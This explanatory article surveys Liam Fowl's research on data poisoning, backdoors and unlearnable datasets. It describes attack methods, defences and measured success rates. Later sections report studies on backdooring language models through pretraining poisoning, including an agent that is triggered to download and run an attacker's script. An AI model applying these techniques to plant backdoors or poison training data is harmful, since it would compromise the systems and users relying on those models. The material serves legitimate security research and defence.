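# Liam Fowl's research on data poisoning and privacy attacks in machine learning

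## Who Liam Fowl is and the ideas his work rests on

Liam Fowl is a mathematician and machine learning researcher who works on the security of training data, the images, text or other records from which a machine learning system learns. From 2020 onward, working with Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland, he helped show that small changes to training images can make a neural network err in chosen ways or learn almost nothing useful. This is data poisoning, which means changing the data someone else will train a model on in order to change how that model behaves. The victim is either the party that trains on the altered data or the resulting model. The group also showed that a dishonest server can extract private data in federated learning, where users keep their data and send a central server only model updates.

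### Career

According to his curriculum vitae, Fowl earned a BS in mathematics at Maryland in 2016 and a PhD in mathematics there in May 2022. His advisers were Goldstein, a computer scientist, and the mathematician Wojciech Czaja.

By November 2022 he was at Google. *Exploring Sequence-to-Sequence Transformer-Transducer Models for Keyword Spotting* (Labrador, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) adapted a speech recogniser to pick out the phrases "Hey Google" and "Okay Google", and Fowl appears among the six authors with a Google affiliation. He still had that affiliation in January 2025 on *3D Gaussian Splatting with Normal Information for Mesh Extraction and Improved Rendering* (Krishnan, Fowl and Duraiswami, 2025), which improved a technique for rebuilding three-dimensional scenes from photographs. Neither paper has much to do with security. In between, he returned to poisoning with *Generating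 Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), which used an image generator to produce better raw material for poisoning attacks. The bibliography *Liam Fowl* lists at least 29 papers between 2019 and 2025, a few of them early versions of others.

### Companies, users and third parties

Fowl's doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning* (2022), gives the fullest account of how his security work fits together. It starts from the premise that modern networks need more data than anyone can check by hand. Fowl describes data collection as an interaction among three parties: companies that train models, users whose data the companies hold, and outsiders who may supply data or take it.

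The attacker and the victim change from chapter to chapter. In the first, a third party attacks a company by planting altered images where the company will scrape them. In the second, a social media company that has to display its users' photographs alters them slightly before release, so that an outsider who scrapes them ends up with a poor model. In the last two, a server attacks users by tampering with the model it sends out for federated learning in order to recover data they meant to keep private. Fowl remarks that users can poison data too, since someone under surveillance might alter personal photographs to make them useless to automated systems. "Attack" is therefore a technical term in this literature, because the same method can be used for sabotage or protection.

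On the first case, where companies train on scraped data, Fowl writes that training data "should be under the same scrutiny as the model itself", because neither human inspection nor a check of the model's accuracy reliably catches the damage.

Opinions like these come mainly from Fowl's thesis and from joint papers, where they belong to all the coauthors. Many of the papers share first authorship, and the thesis includes notes on who did what. For the attack on a company's scraped data, Fowl says he jointly conceived the central mechanism and did a substantial amount of the large-scale experiments and a substantial portion of the writing. For the work on protecting a released dataset, he says he did most of the experiments and most of the writing.

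### How a network learns, and how to fool it

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and the rest for testing. An image classifier is a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It turns the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, such as a photograph of a dog, into ten probabilities, one for each class.

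The loss measures how wrong that answer is. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, which for this photograph comes down to

loss = −log(probability assigned to "dog").

If the correct label is "dog", a network that gives it a 90% probability has a loss of about 0.1, while one that gives it 10% has a loss of about 2.3.

The gradient is the list of numbers saying how the loss changes with each parameter. For ResNet-18, a network that Fowl's papers use again and again, the list has about 11 million entries. A training step moves every parameter a little way against its entry:

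θ ← θ − η · (gradient of the loss with respect to θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. In practice each step uses a small batch of images, often 128, and training repeats the step thousands of times.

The same calculus can be applied to the pixels. An attacker can hold a trained network's parameters fixed, compute how the loss changes with each pixel of the dog photograph, and change the pixel values to raise the loss. The result is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that an already trained model misclassifies it. The network may label the altered photograph "cat" even though a person still sees a dog.

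The most common method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker changes the image slightly to increase the model's loss, brings any pixel that has changed by more than the perturbation bound ε back within that bound, and repeats. The usual bound is ε = 8/255 of the full pixel range, so on a scale of 0 to 255, a pixel that starts at 120 must end between 112 and 128.

Changes that small are enough to make an ordinary network misclassify almost every image. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tested a ResNet-18 that classified 94.75% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.0% under a 20-step PGD attack.

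Adversarial training is the standard remedy. At every training step the defender first attacks the current network, then trains on the resulting images with their correct labels. In symbols, the defender looks for

the θ that minimises the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(F(x + δ; θ), y) ],

where F is the network, L the loss, x an image, y its label and δ the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. A ResNet-18 trained this way kept 44.46% accuracy under the same attack, but its accuracy on clean images fell to 76.54%. The method is slow as well. For one small network, adversarial training took 41 hours on a single graphics card, against about 5 for the same number of updates on clean images.

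### Early work on robustness

Fowl's first papers with Goldstein's group, from 2019 and 2020, were mostly about defending against attacks of this kind. They are now of historical interest, but the later poisoning work reused one of their ideas.

Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". Goldblum and colleagues trained the student to give the same answer on an attacked image that the teacher gives on the clean one. A student small enough for a phone reached 50.22% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.90% for the same network after ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary distillation was less reliable, and one teacher with 45.75% accuracy under attack produced a student with 5.46%. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still examines why robust teachers fail.

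Two further papers dealt with few-shot learning, the recognition of new classes from a handful of examples. Meta-learning, traditionally the leading approach according to *A Complete Survey on Contemporary Methods, Emerging Paradigms and Hybrid Approaches* (2024), trains a network by repeatedly simulating this task. Each round fine-tunes the network on a few "support" images, tests it on separate "query" images, and then adjusts the parameters from which the fine-tuning started. Goldblum, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Unraveling Meta-Learning*, found that some meta-learning methods produce networks that cluster images of one class more tightly in their internal representation. With an added penalty for loose clusters, ordinary training performed nearly as well as meta-learning, and sometimes better, and ran up to 13 times faster.

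Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, trained for robustness in the same loop by attacking the query images but not the support images. Each correction then moves the starting parameters toward ones that withstand attack after fine-tuning on a few normal photographs. With five examples per class on Mini-ImageNet, a common test set, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 31.52%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 73.01% to 57.87%. Fine-tuning an adversarially trained network, the obvious alternative, gave 25.33% accuracy under attack.

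### Attacks on the training data

An adversarial example is a test-time attack. The attacker needs access to the dog photograph just before the network processes it, but not to the training data. A poisoner tampers with some of the training data earlier and usually cannot alter the photograph.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the victim model to label one chosen photograph, say of a particular dog, as "cat". The attacker leaves that photograph unaltered and instead changes some of the cat images in the training set. The attack is hard to notice because the model's accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changes.

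A backdoor is a hidden weakness that makes a model err whenever a chosen mark, the trigger, appears in its input. If the trigger is a small coloured patch, the model labels any dog photograph with the patch "cat" but still labels other dog photographs correctly. The attacker needs access to the training data and later to the input, so Fowl considers that a backdoor attack assumes more access than either targeted poisoning or a test-time attack. With that access, the attacker can cause errors on photographs nobody chose in advance.

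Availability poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on every class. Souri and colleagues point out that, against deep networks, it often requires changing a large proportion of the training data. This is hard for an outsider to do, but not for an owner who controls the whole dataset. Data that its owner has altered so that models trained on it fail is called unlearnable data.

The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker may change. Most of the attacks in Fowl's work are clean-label, meaning that a poisoned cat image still looks to a person like a correctly labelled cat. The attacker achieves this by keeping the change to every pixel within a bound ε, as in PGD. Older attacks often swapped the labels, which requires some control over the victim's labelling and is easier for an inspector to spot.

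One general defence is to limit how much any single image can affect the model. Differential privacy uses noise to limit how much any one record can affect what is released or learned. Suppose two training runs differ only in whether the dog photograph is in the dataset. Differential privacy requires every possible outcome to be almost equally likely in both, within a fixed factor and, in common versions, a tiny extra allowance. Training usually achieves this by capping the size of each example's gradient and then adding random noise before each update. This reduces a poisoned image's influence on the model. It also protects privacy, because an outcome that barely depends on the photograph reveals little about it. Fowl compares this trade-off to that of adversarial training, since each defence weakens the attack it targets but considerably reduces accuracy on clean data.

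### Why poisoning is a two-level problem

Someone making an adversarial example has a trained network to work on, or at least one to imitate. A poisoner has to choose the altered images before the victim trains, without knowing the final parameters, which depend on the alterations.

For targeted poisoning the problem looks like this:

choose the changes Δ to minimise L(F(z; θ(Δ)), "cat"),

where θ(Δ) is the θ that minimises the average over i of L(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

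Here z is the chosen dog photograph and Δᵢ is the change to training image i, which must stay within ε and is zero for every image outside the poison budget. The first line is the attacker's goal for the trained model, and the second is the victim's ordinary training. For a backdoor, the first line becomes the average loss over many photographs carrying the trigger, again with "cat" as the label. For availability poisoning, the attacker instead maximises the loss on clean images with their true labels.

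With very simple models, an attacker can sometimes solve the second line exactly and substitute the answer into the first. With a deep network, this is infeasible. To learn which way to nudge one pixel, the attacker would have to work out how the nudge alters the first training step, how that alters the second, and so on to the end. The CIFAR-10 victims in the thesis train for 40 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 128, so the attacker would have to trace back through more than 15,000 steps for a single improvement to the poisons. Even then, the answer would hold for only one training run. The victim starts from random parameters and shuffles, crops and flips the images at random, and the attacker knows none of those choices.

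Attacks on deep networks therefore rely on shortcuts. Meta-learning, the subject of Fowl's early work, has the same nested structure, with fine-tuning inside and a correction outside. MetaPoison (2020), which Fowl co-authored, borrowed meta-learning's shortcut of tracing through only a few training steps. Witches' Brew (2021) used gradient matching, which alters training examples so that their gradient points in the same direction as the gradient the attacker wants. "Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons" (2021) avoided the two-level problem by attacking an already trained network as a stand-in for the victim. Shortcuts have to be tested by experiment, which is laborious. To test a single poisoned version of CIFAR-10, Fowl and his co-authors trained eight victim networks, each from a new random start.

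## Poisoning a small part of the training data to cause chosen errors

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) illustrates targeted poisoning with a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants the system to classify one particular bag as safe, and can alter only a small part of the training set. The trained system passes its tests and works normally on other luggage, but misclassifies that bag.

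In most of the paper's experiments, the attacker knows the victim's network architecture and has a network of that type trained on clean data, but cannot predict the random choices in the victim's training.

### Gradient matching

An attacker with no restrictions could add the dog photograph to the training set with the label "cat". Training would then directly lower the loss for that wrong answer. A clean-label attacker cannot use wrong labels, but can alter real cat images so that training on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction.

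Let a be the gradient of the loss on the dog photograph when its label is "cat", and let p be the summed gradient of the altered cat images with their correct labels. The attacker changes the pixels of the cat images, within ε, to minimise

1 − (a · p) / (‖a‖ ‖p‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because gradients vary so much in length during training that matching length too would be infeasible.

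A network with only two parameters is enough to show why this works. Suppose a = (3, 4) and p = (4, 3). Both have length 5 and their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. If the victim takes a training step on the altered cats with a learning rate of 0.01, the parameters move by −0.01 × (4, 3), and the attacker's loss changes by about

−0.01 × (3×4 + 4×3) = −0.24.

The victim has taken an ordinary step towards recognising cats, but the step has also made the network more likely to call the dog photograph a cat. Clean images tend to have the opposite effect. If their gradient is (4, −4), its dot product with a is 12 − 16 = −4, and a step at the same learning rate raises the attacker's loss by 0.04. Six such steps would undo the poisoned one, so over the whole of training the poisons have to lower the attacker's loss by more than the clean images raise it.

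The paper supports the method with a theorem adapted from a classical result in optimisation. If each training step is small enough, and the cosine between the victim's gradient and the attacker's eventually stays above a fixed positive number, then training keeps lowering the attacker's loss, and the gradient of that loss shrinks to zero.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the alignment lasts, which Geiping and colleagues acknowledge is their strongest assumption. The attacker optimises the alignment only at the clean network's parameters, while the victim starts from different parameters and passes through thousands of other settings during training. Even if the alignment lasts, a gradient of zero means only that the attacker's loss has levelled off, which could happen before the network misclassifies the target image as intended. The case for the attack therefore rests on experiments.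 In one, the average cosine similarity stayed positive throughout training when a ResNet-18 learned from poisoned data, and turned negative when it learned from clean data.

To make the poisons, the attacker starts with random changes to the cat images and improves them over 250 steps. The attacker does this from eight random starts and keeps the version with the best alignment. At each step, the attacker also randomly shifts, crops and flips the images, as the victim will. On CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget and ε = 16/255, poisons made without these transformations succeeded every time against victims that left their images unaltered, but only 32.5% of the time against victims that cropped and flipped them. Using the transformations when making the poisons raised the success rate against victims that cropped and flipped their images to 91.25%.

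### How well it works

For each experiment, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random cases, each with its own target photograph and false label, and trained eight new victim models per case. They counted a success only when a victim model classified the target under the exact label the attacker wanted.

Their main result is on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. When an attacker altered 0.05% of the images by at most 8/255 per pixel, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the data gave the target image the attacker's chosen label 80% of the time.

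MetaPoison was the first attack to work against deep networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but it required too much computation for a dataset as large as ImageNet. It traces back through two simulated training steps, which use both clean and poisoned data, and averages the result over 24 networks at different stages of training. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as 8,900 passes through the training set. Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet this way would take more than 500 days on one graphics card (GPU).

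Gradient matching took under four GPU hours. It needs just one trained network, which an attacker can download, and it computes training gradients only for the images it alters. It also succeeded more often than MetaPoison, 90% of the time compared with 42.5%, against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images altered and ε = 16/255.

The figures drop under stricter conditions. A benchmark that Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues published in 2020 uses 100 fixed cases on CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget and a bound of 8/255. On this benchmark, the attack succeeded 45% of the time against a ResNet-18, the architecture the attacker had prepared for, and 8% of the time against VGG11, an older and quite different design. Earlier attacks had succeeded at most 4% of the time against any network in the benchmark. When the attacker prepared for several designs at once, by making poisons on six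 networks of three types, success against VGG11 rose to 35%.

The test closest to real-world use was on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing the model's design. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a copy of ImageNet poisoned for a single target, with a much looser bound of 32/255. The false label was among the model's top five guesses in all five runs, but came first in only one. The poison clearly had some effect on a commercial system, but one success in five runs on one target is weak evidence that the attack is reliable.

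### Sleeper Agent

Gradient matching in this form often fails when the attacker wants errors on more than one photograph. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to backdoors, with a small colourful patch as the trigger. The attacker's gradient is now an average over many dog photographs with the patch added. The poisons are still faintly altered cat images, and the patch appears nowhere in the training data.

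This goal was harder and required two additions to the attack. First, the attacker alters the cat images with the largest gradients, since these images influence training the most, instead of choosing them at random. Second, the attacker stops several times while making the poisons to retrain the stand-in network on them, because a network trained only on clean data poorly predicts how a victim trained on poisoned data will behave. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 34% of the time with neither addition, 59% with retraining alone, 63% with image selection alone and 85% with both.

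The 85% success rate is for 500 poisoned images, 1% of the training set, with ε = 16/255. The victims' accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor. With 50 images, or 0.1%, success fell to 25%. On ImageNet, it was 44% with 0.05% of the images altered. When the attacker prepared the poisons on a single ResNet-18 and the victim used another architecture, success was about 30%. Souri and colleagues caution that success varied widely with the choice of classes, with the attack working on almost every patched image in some cases and very few in others.

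In separate work, described in Anthropic's 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents", researchers deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into language models and found that the backdoors survived safety training.

### Defences and their costs

Souri and colleagues tried several existing defences against their attack on CIFAR-10, again with a 1% budget and ε = 16/255.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
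|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 92% |
| Filtering by spectral signatures | 37% | 90% |
| Filtering by activation clustering | 15% | 72% |
| Differential privacy | 13% | 70% |
| Data augmentation (mixup) | 70% | 91% |
| Screening of inputs at test time (STRIP) | 63% | 92% |

The two filters discard training images whose internal representations in the network stand out. This works against older attacks, which push the poisons into an unusual position, but gradient matching leaves the poisons spread out much like clean images. In *Witches' Brew*, filtering did little better than random guessing. The stricter filter in the table stopped most of the backdoors but lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

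Differential privacy causes a similar loss of accuracy. Geiping and colleagues lost more than 20 points when they used it to push the success rate of their own attack below 15%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, barely reduces accuracy but does little to stop the attack. None of these defenses would appeal much to a company with no particular reason to suspect that its data has been poisoned.

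Fowl also worked on a defence designed for the purpose. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training to poisons. At each training step the defender:

1. splits the batch at random, with about three quarters of the images serving as practice poisons and the rest as practice targets;
2. picks a false label for the targets, namely the commonest label among the practice poisons;
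3. runs five steps of gradient matching to alter the poisons so that they push the targets towards that label;
4. trains on the whole batch with the correct labels.

The defender has an advantage over a real attacker because it can make the practice poisons using the network being trained rather than a stand-in.

This defence cut the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0% over 20 trials, even though the attacker had prepared the poisons on a network trained with the same defence. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, a much smaller loss than with differential privacy, but training time rose from about 16 minutes to 4 hours 14 minutes. With only 20 trials, the attack's true success rate could still be above 10%.

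The defense did less well against ordinary backdoors with a visible patch. In one test, the attacker stamped either a noisy checkerboard or a Firefox logo on 5% of the training images. Against an undefended network, the checkerboard worked 70% of the time and the logo 80%. Training against the worst patch the defender could compute took about six hours and barely helped. CutMix, an existing form of data augmentation that pastes in pieces of other training images, reduced the success rate to about 26% for both patches, with almost no loss of accuracy or added time.

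### How hard the target is

Averaging success rates over ten random photographs can hide large differences between them. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (first circulated in 2025 and since revised), Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes. They tried all nine false labels for each photograph, making 900 attacks, and tested each attack on eight victim models. The average success rate was 79%, not far from the original results, but 59% of the attacks succeeded against every victim, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

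Xu and colleagues found that they could often predict how easy a photograph would be to poison without running an attack. They trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each test photograph received its correct label during training. The attack succeeded 47% of the time for the aeroplanes that the networks labelled correctly most often, against 94% for those they labelled correctly least often. Some targets were easy because a clean network already gave them the false label, which happened in 1,135 of the 9,000 pairings of photograph and label that they examined across all ten classes. This method was less dependable on TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes and fewer images of each, where the most consistently recognised photographs were not always the hardest to poison.

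In the luggage example, the published averages may understate the danger from an attacker who can use any misread bag, since that attacker can pick an easy one, but an attacker who needs a particular bag to get through may find that it is a hard case. Xu and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the training data, architecture and training method, so the 47% success rate on hard targets is for an attacker with all of that knowledge.

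### Poisoning language models

*Witches' Brew* (2020) concludes that poisoning is a credible threat even to large-scale systems, which at the time meant ImageNet classifiers. The largest systems are now language models, which learn from text scraped from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text, each with a normal opening, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

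Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but not when it included 100. The extra clean text that larger models train on did not weaken the attack, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Fowl's papers usually measure poison as a percentage of the training data, so they may make very large datasets seem safer than they are. However, gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

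The method is also much cruder than gradient matching. A language model learns to predict the next piece of its training text, so an attacker who writes the text also writes the label. The trigger and the bad behaviour can appear openly in the document because nobody reads most of the training text. The attacker needs no stand-in network or gradients. The attack is closer to the old image backdoors, which used a visible patch and a wrong label, than to Sleeper Agent.

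Gradient matching can be applied to text, but with some difficulty, because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) solved this by treating each position in a document as a weighted mixture of all possible tokens (words or pieces of words), adjusting the weights by gradient matching, and then drawing real tokens from the mixtures. With less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned, models learned to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data.

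The aim was to let a dataset's owner detect who had trained on it, which only required the secret response to rank among a model's top 20 guesses. Making a model produce the response is harder. Placing the secret openly in the training text worked better than hiding it, so an attacker who doesn't expect anyone to inspect the text has little reason to hide it.

Two studies from 2026 test whether such attacks would work outside the laboratory. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked how much text planted in web comments would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when text was extracted from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying these three rates gives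 about 0.13%, and Graf and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents through, which automated posting could do.

The estimate combines two different kinds of poison, though. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were full of gibberish, while the simulated comments were short questions and answers of about 38 words. Some developers also use a model to rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that this eliminates gibberish attacks, but about two thirds of false claims in natural prose survive. An attacker who relied on comments might need many more than 250, or a different kind of attack.

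Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned only the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request might include. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model ran the script at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. It performed no worse on normal tasks.

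That budget comes to about half a million documents, far more than 250. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 1.4%. But the rare string was a much weaker trigger even at the full budget, where it reached only 10.5%. Hu and colleagues did not try the file path with fewer documents, so it is unknown how few documents someone would need to plant the more dangerous backdoor.

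It is also unclear whether larger models are more at risk. Hu and colleagues found that the file-path attack's success rate rose from 13% in the smallest model to 93% in the largest. Graf and colleagues used poison that encouraged a mild preference for one company over another, and found that larger models lost more of the effect in later training. The results may differ because a fixed command is more durable than a preference. Neither study tested models with more than 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

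Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical writing and simply stated that the trigger called for the command. Demonstrations of the behaviour, which a filter could spot more easily, reached only 3.2%. Because the most effective documents would be hard to filter out, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. This attack has to end in a command, whatever the trigger looks like.

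## Altering a whole dataset so that others cannot train on it

In targeted poisoning, an outsider plants a few altered images in someone else's training set. With unlearnable data, the owner poisons the data and the victim is whoever takes it. The owner might be a social media company, and the victim a firm such as Clearview AI that scrapes users' photographs to train facial recognition systems.

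Altering the photographs before posting them would give those users some privacy. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, add a commercial motive, since a company's models lose their advantage if competitors can train on the same pictures. An owner can also let selected people train on the data. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a company that publishes unlearnable dashboard-camera images and gives approved researchers a secret key for removing the noise.

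### A first attempt with gradient matching

The group's first method adapted gradient matching from *Witches' Brew*. The owner alters every image, and the gradient to match is no longer that of one chosen mistake. It comes from a "reverse" loss, computed over the clean dataset:

reverse loss = −log(1 − probability assigned to the correct label).

This loss is about 2.3 when the network gives the correct label a 90% probability and about 0.1 when the probability is 10%, the reverse of the ordinary loss. Training on the altered images should therefore make a victim network less likely to predict the correct labels of clean ones.

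With a perturbation bound of ε = 8/255, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.2% to 36.8% when the victim used the training routine the owner had planned for. With a routine from an independent code library, it fell only to 55.3%, and the group measured 54% in a later retest. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 37.6%. Face recognition accuracy fell less, from 91.0% to 85.5% at the same bound, though Fowl and colleagues argue that a few percentage points can matter between commercial rivals.

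The method suits a company that receives photographs one at a time. In one test, the owner used only 10% of the data to prepare the attack and altered each image independently, and the victim's accuracy fell to 36.4%. With 5% of the data, it fell only to 59.6%.

### Adversarial examples as poisons

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, instead added noise to each image to make the loss as small as possible. The noise makes the correct label so easy to predict that the network has almost nothing left to learn from the picture. This cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 19.9%. They also tried noise that raises the loss on each image separately, and concluded that it could not stop a network from learning.

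Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, found that it could. The owner trains one network on clean data, freezes its parameters θ*, and turns every image into an adversarial example against that network. This replaces the two-level problem with an ordinary attack on a fixed model. The untargeted version is:

choose the changes δ to maximise the sum over i of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), yᵢ).

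The class-targeted version is:

choose the changes δ to minimise the sum over i of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), g(yᵢ)).

In both objectives, every pixel change stays within ε, and the owner releases the altered image with its original label yᵢ. The function g maps each class to a different class, and no two classes map to the same one. Fowl says in his thesis that he jointly conceived this second objective, that Preetum Nakkiran had independently suggested it, and that another group tested it at about the same time.

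The two groups' results may conflict because Huang and colleagues used 20 steps of projected gradient descent, while Fowl and colleagues used 250. In the later paper's experiments, the victim's accuracy was 76.4% after a one-step attack, 16.5% after 50 steps, and 6.3% after 250. In his thesis, Fowl also credits the random crops and flips applied while making the poisons, but leaving them out raised the victim's accuracy only from 6.2% to 7.0%.

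This table shows how a ResNet-18 performed on clean CIFAR-10 test images after training on each kind of altered data, with ε = 8/255.

| Alteration to the training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.6% |
| Random noise | 90.5% |
| Gradient matching | 53.7% |
| Unlearnable Examples | 19.9% |
| Adversarial examples, class-targeted | 7.3% |
| Adversarial examples, untargeted | 6.3% |

The owner did not need to know the architecture of the victim's model. Untargeted poisons made on a ResNet-18 held four other architectures to between 6% and 11% accuracy. However, untargeted results varied with the random starting point, and the untargeted figures come from one of the more effective datasets the group produced. An owner could make several versions and release the most effective one, but the class-targeted attack is more reliable.

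The targeted attack is also far stronger on ImageNet, where it cut accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5%, while the untargeted attack cut it only to 36.6%. An untargeted attack tends to push images towards a few of the 1,000 classes, so the noise is only weakly related to an image's label. Fowl and colleagues released code for generating the poisoned dataset, which they call ImageNet-P, so that others could work on defences.

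In a face recognition experiment, Fowl and his colleagues altered only the photographs of 50 people in a training set of more than 10,000 people. Recognition accuracy for those 50 fell from 86% to 8%, while Huang and colleagues' method reduced it to 16%.

### Useful features under the wrong labels

An accuracy of 6.3% is below the 10% expected from guessing, so the victim network must have learned something systematic and wrong. Suppose g pairs "dog" with "cat". The owner changes a dog photograph until the clean-trained network classifies it as a cat, then releases it labelled "dog". A person still sees a dog, but the image now contains faint patterns that networks use to recognise cats.

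The victim trains on thousands of such pictures and learns to associate these patterns with the label "dog". An ordinary photograph of a cat contains the same patterns, so the victim labels it "dog" too. Fowl and colleagues found that victims across the classes confused the same pairs that the owner had chosen. The victims fitted the altered training images almost perfectly, but a ResNet-18 correctly classified only 6.2% of the same images in their original form.

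If this explanation is right, the altered pictures should become useful for training once their labels match their hidden patterns. Fowl and colleagues relabelled each image with the output of the owner's network, so the altered picture of a dog was labelled "cat". Training on the relabelled images raised accuracy on clean images from 6.3% to 75.7% when the new labels were the network's full probabilities, and to 79.0% when each label was a single class.

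The owner's labels pass on some information about its network, as a teacher's labels do in distillation, but not enough to explain the recovery. When the group had the same network label photographs of house numbers with CIFAR-10 classes, a victim trained on them reached 30.2% accuracy. In another test, the group removed every cat photograph from the relabelled data. The victim still learned to recognise clean cats, from pictures of another class that the owner had altered to resemble cats.

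Together these tests are strong evidence that the altered images carry real information about the wrong classes. They do not explain why the victim model fails to learn from the dog, which is still plainly visible in the picture and correctly labelled. They also do not give the scraper a way to use the data, because relabelling requires the owner's network or enough clean data to train a similar one.

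### Clean data and adversarial training

A scraper may have collected some photographs before the owner began altering them. Fowl and colleagues tested this by leaving part of CIFAR-10 clean.

| Clean share of the dataset | Trained on the clean part alone | Trained on clean and altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.3% | 85.3% |
| 20% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 92.2% |
| 80% | 93.9% | 93.7% |

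The method fails as sabotage here, because a scraper with even a little clean data loses almost nothing by adding the altered images. It works better as protection. In the first row, the altered 90% of the dataset adds three points, whereas the same images unaltered would have added about 12. The owner has kept most of the value of those images from the scraper, but cannot stop the scraper from training a decent classifier on other data.

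The face experiment fits this pattern. The victim had clean photographs of thousands of other people but no clean photographs of the 50 people it was meant to recognize. Someone whose friends post unaltered pictures of them would probably get less protection.

Adversarial training is the more serious problem. Each original image lies within ε of its altered copy, so a victim model that learns to give the same answer everywhere within ε of the altered image will also classify the original correctly. On the class-targeted CIFAR-10 poisons, adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.0%. All the other defences did far worse, including training with differential privacy (24.6%) and mixup (15.9%).

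Fowl and colleagues reply that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy even on clean data. On unpoisoned ImageNet, it reduces the accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 47.9%. The reply is fair for large and varied datasets, where the scraper would use a lot of computing time and end up with a mediocre model. It is weaker for small datasets, since 83% accuracy could be enough for many uses.

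The owner also needs a network trained on clean data before altering anything. A social media company can easily supply one, but a user with a few dozen photographs would need a suitable model that someone else has published.

### Later methods and attempts at a guarantee

Others in Goldstein's group removed the need for a trained network by generating the noise with a simple rule (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, 2022). After a random start, each new noise value is a weighted sum of eight nearby values already generated, with a different fixed set of weights for each class. The noise looks complicated, but a three-layer network with parameters set by hand can separate it by class perfectly.

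Their reasoning helps explain why a network can neglect the dog in an image. A network tends to learn the simplest pattern that predicts the label, so if the noise is simpler than the shape of a dog, training can succeed without the network learning that shape. The noise cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.6% to 11.8%, and mixup did not help the victim. Making the noise requires no graphics card, whereas making the main CIFAR-10 poison from Fowl's paper took about six hours on four of them.

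The noise also did some harm when a scraper had clean data. A network trained on a clean 5% of CIFAR-10 reached 75.0% accuracy, and adding the other 95% with this noise lowered that to 62.7%. But strong enough adversarial training still brought accuracy to about 81%, the same as adversarial training on clean data. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) addressed that weakness with noise designed to keep the loss low even during adversarial training.

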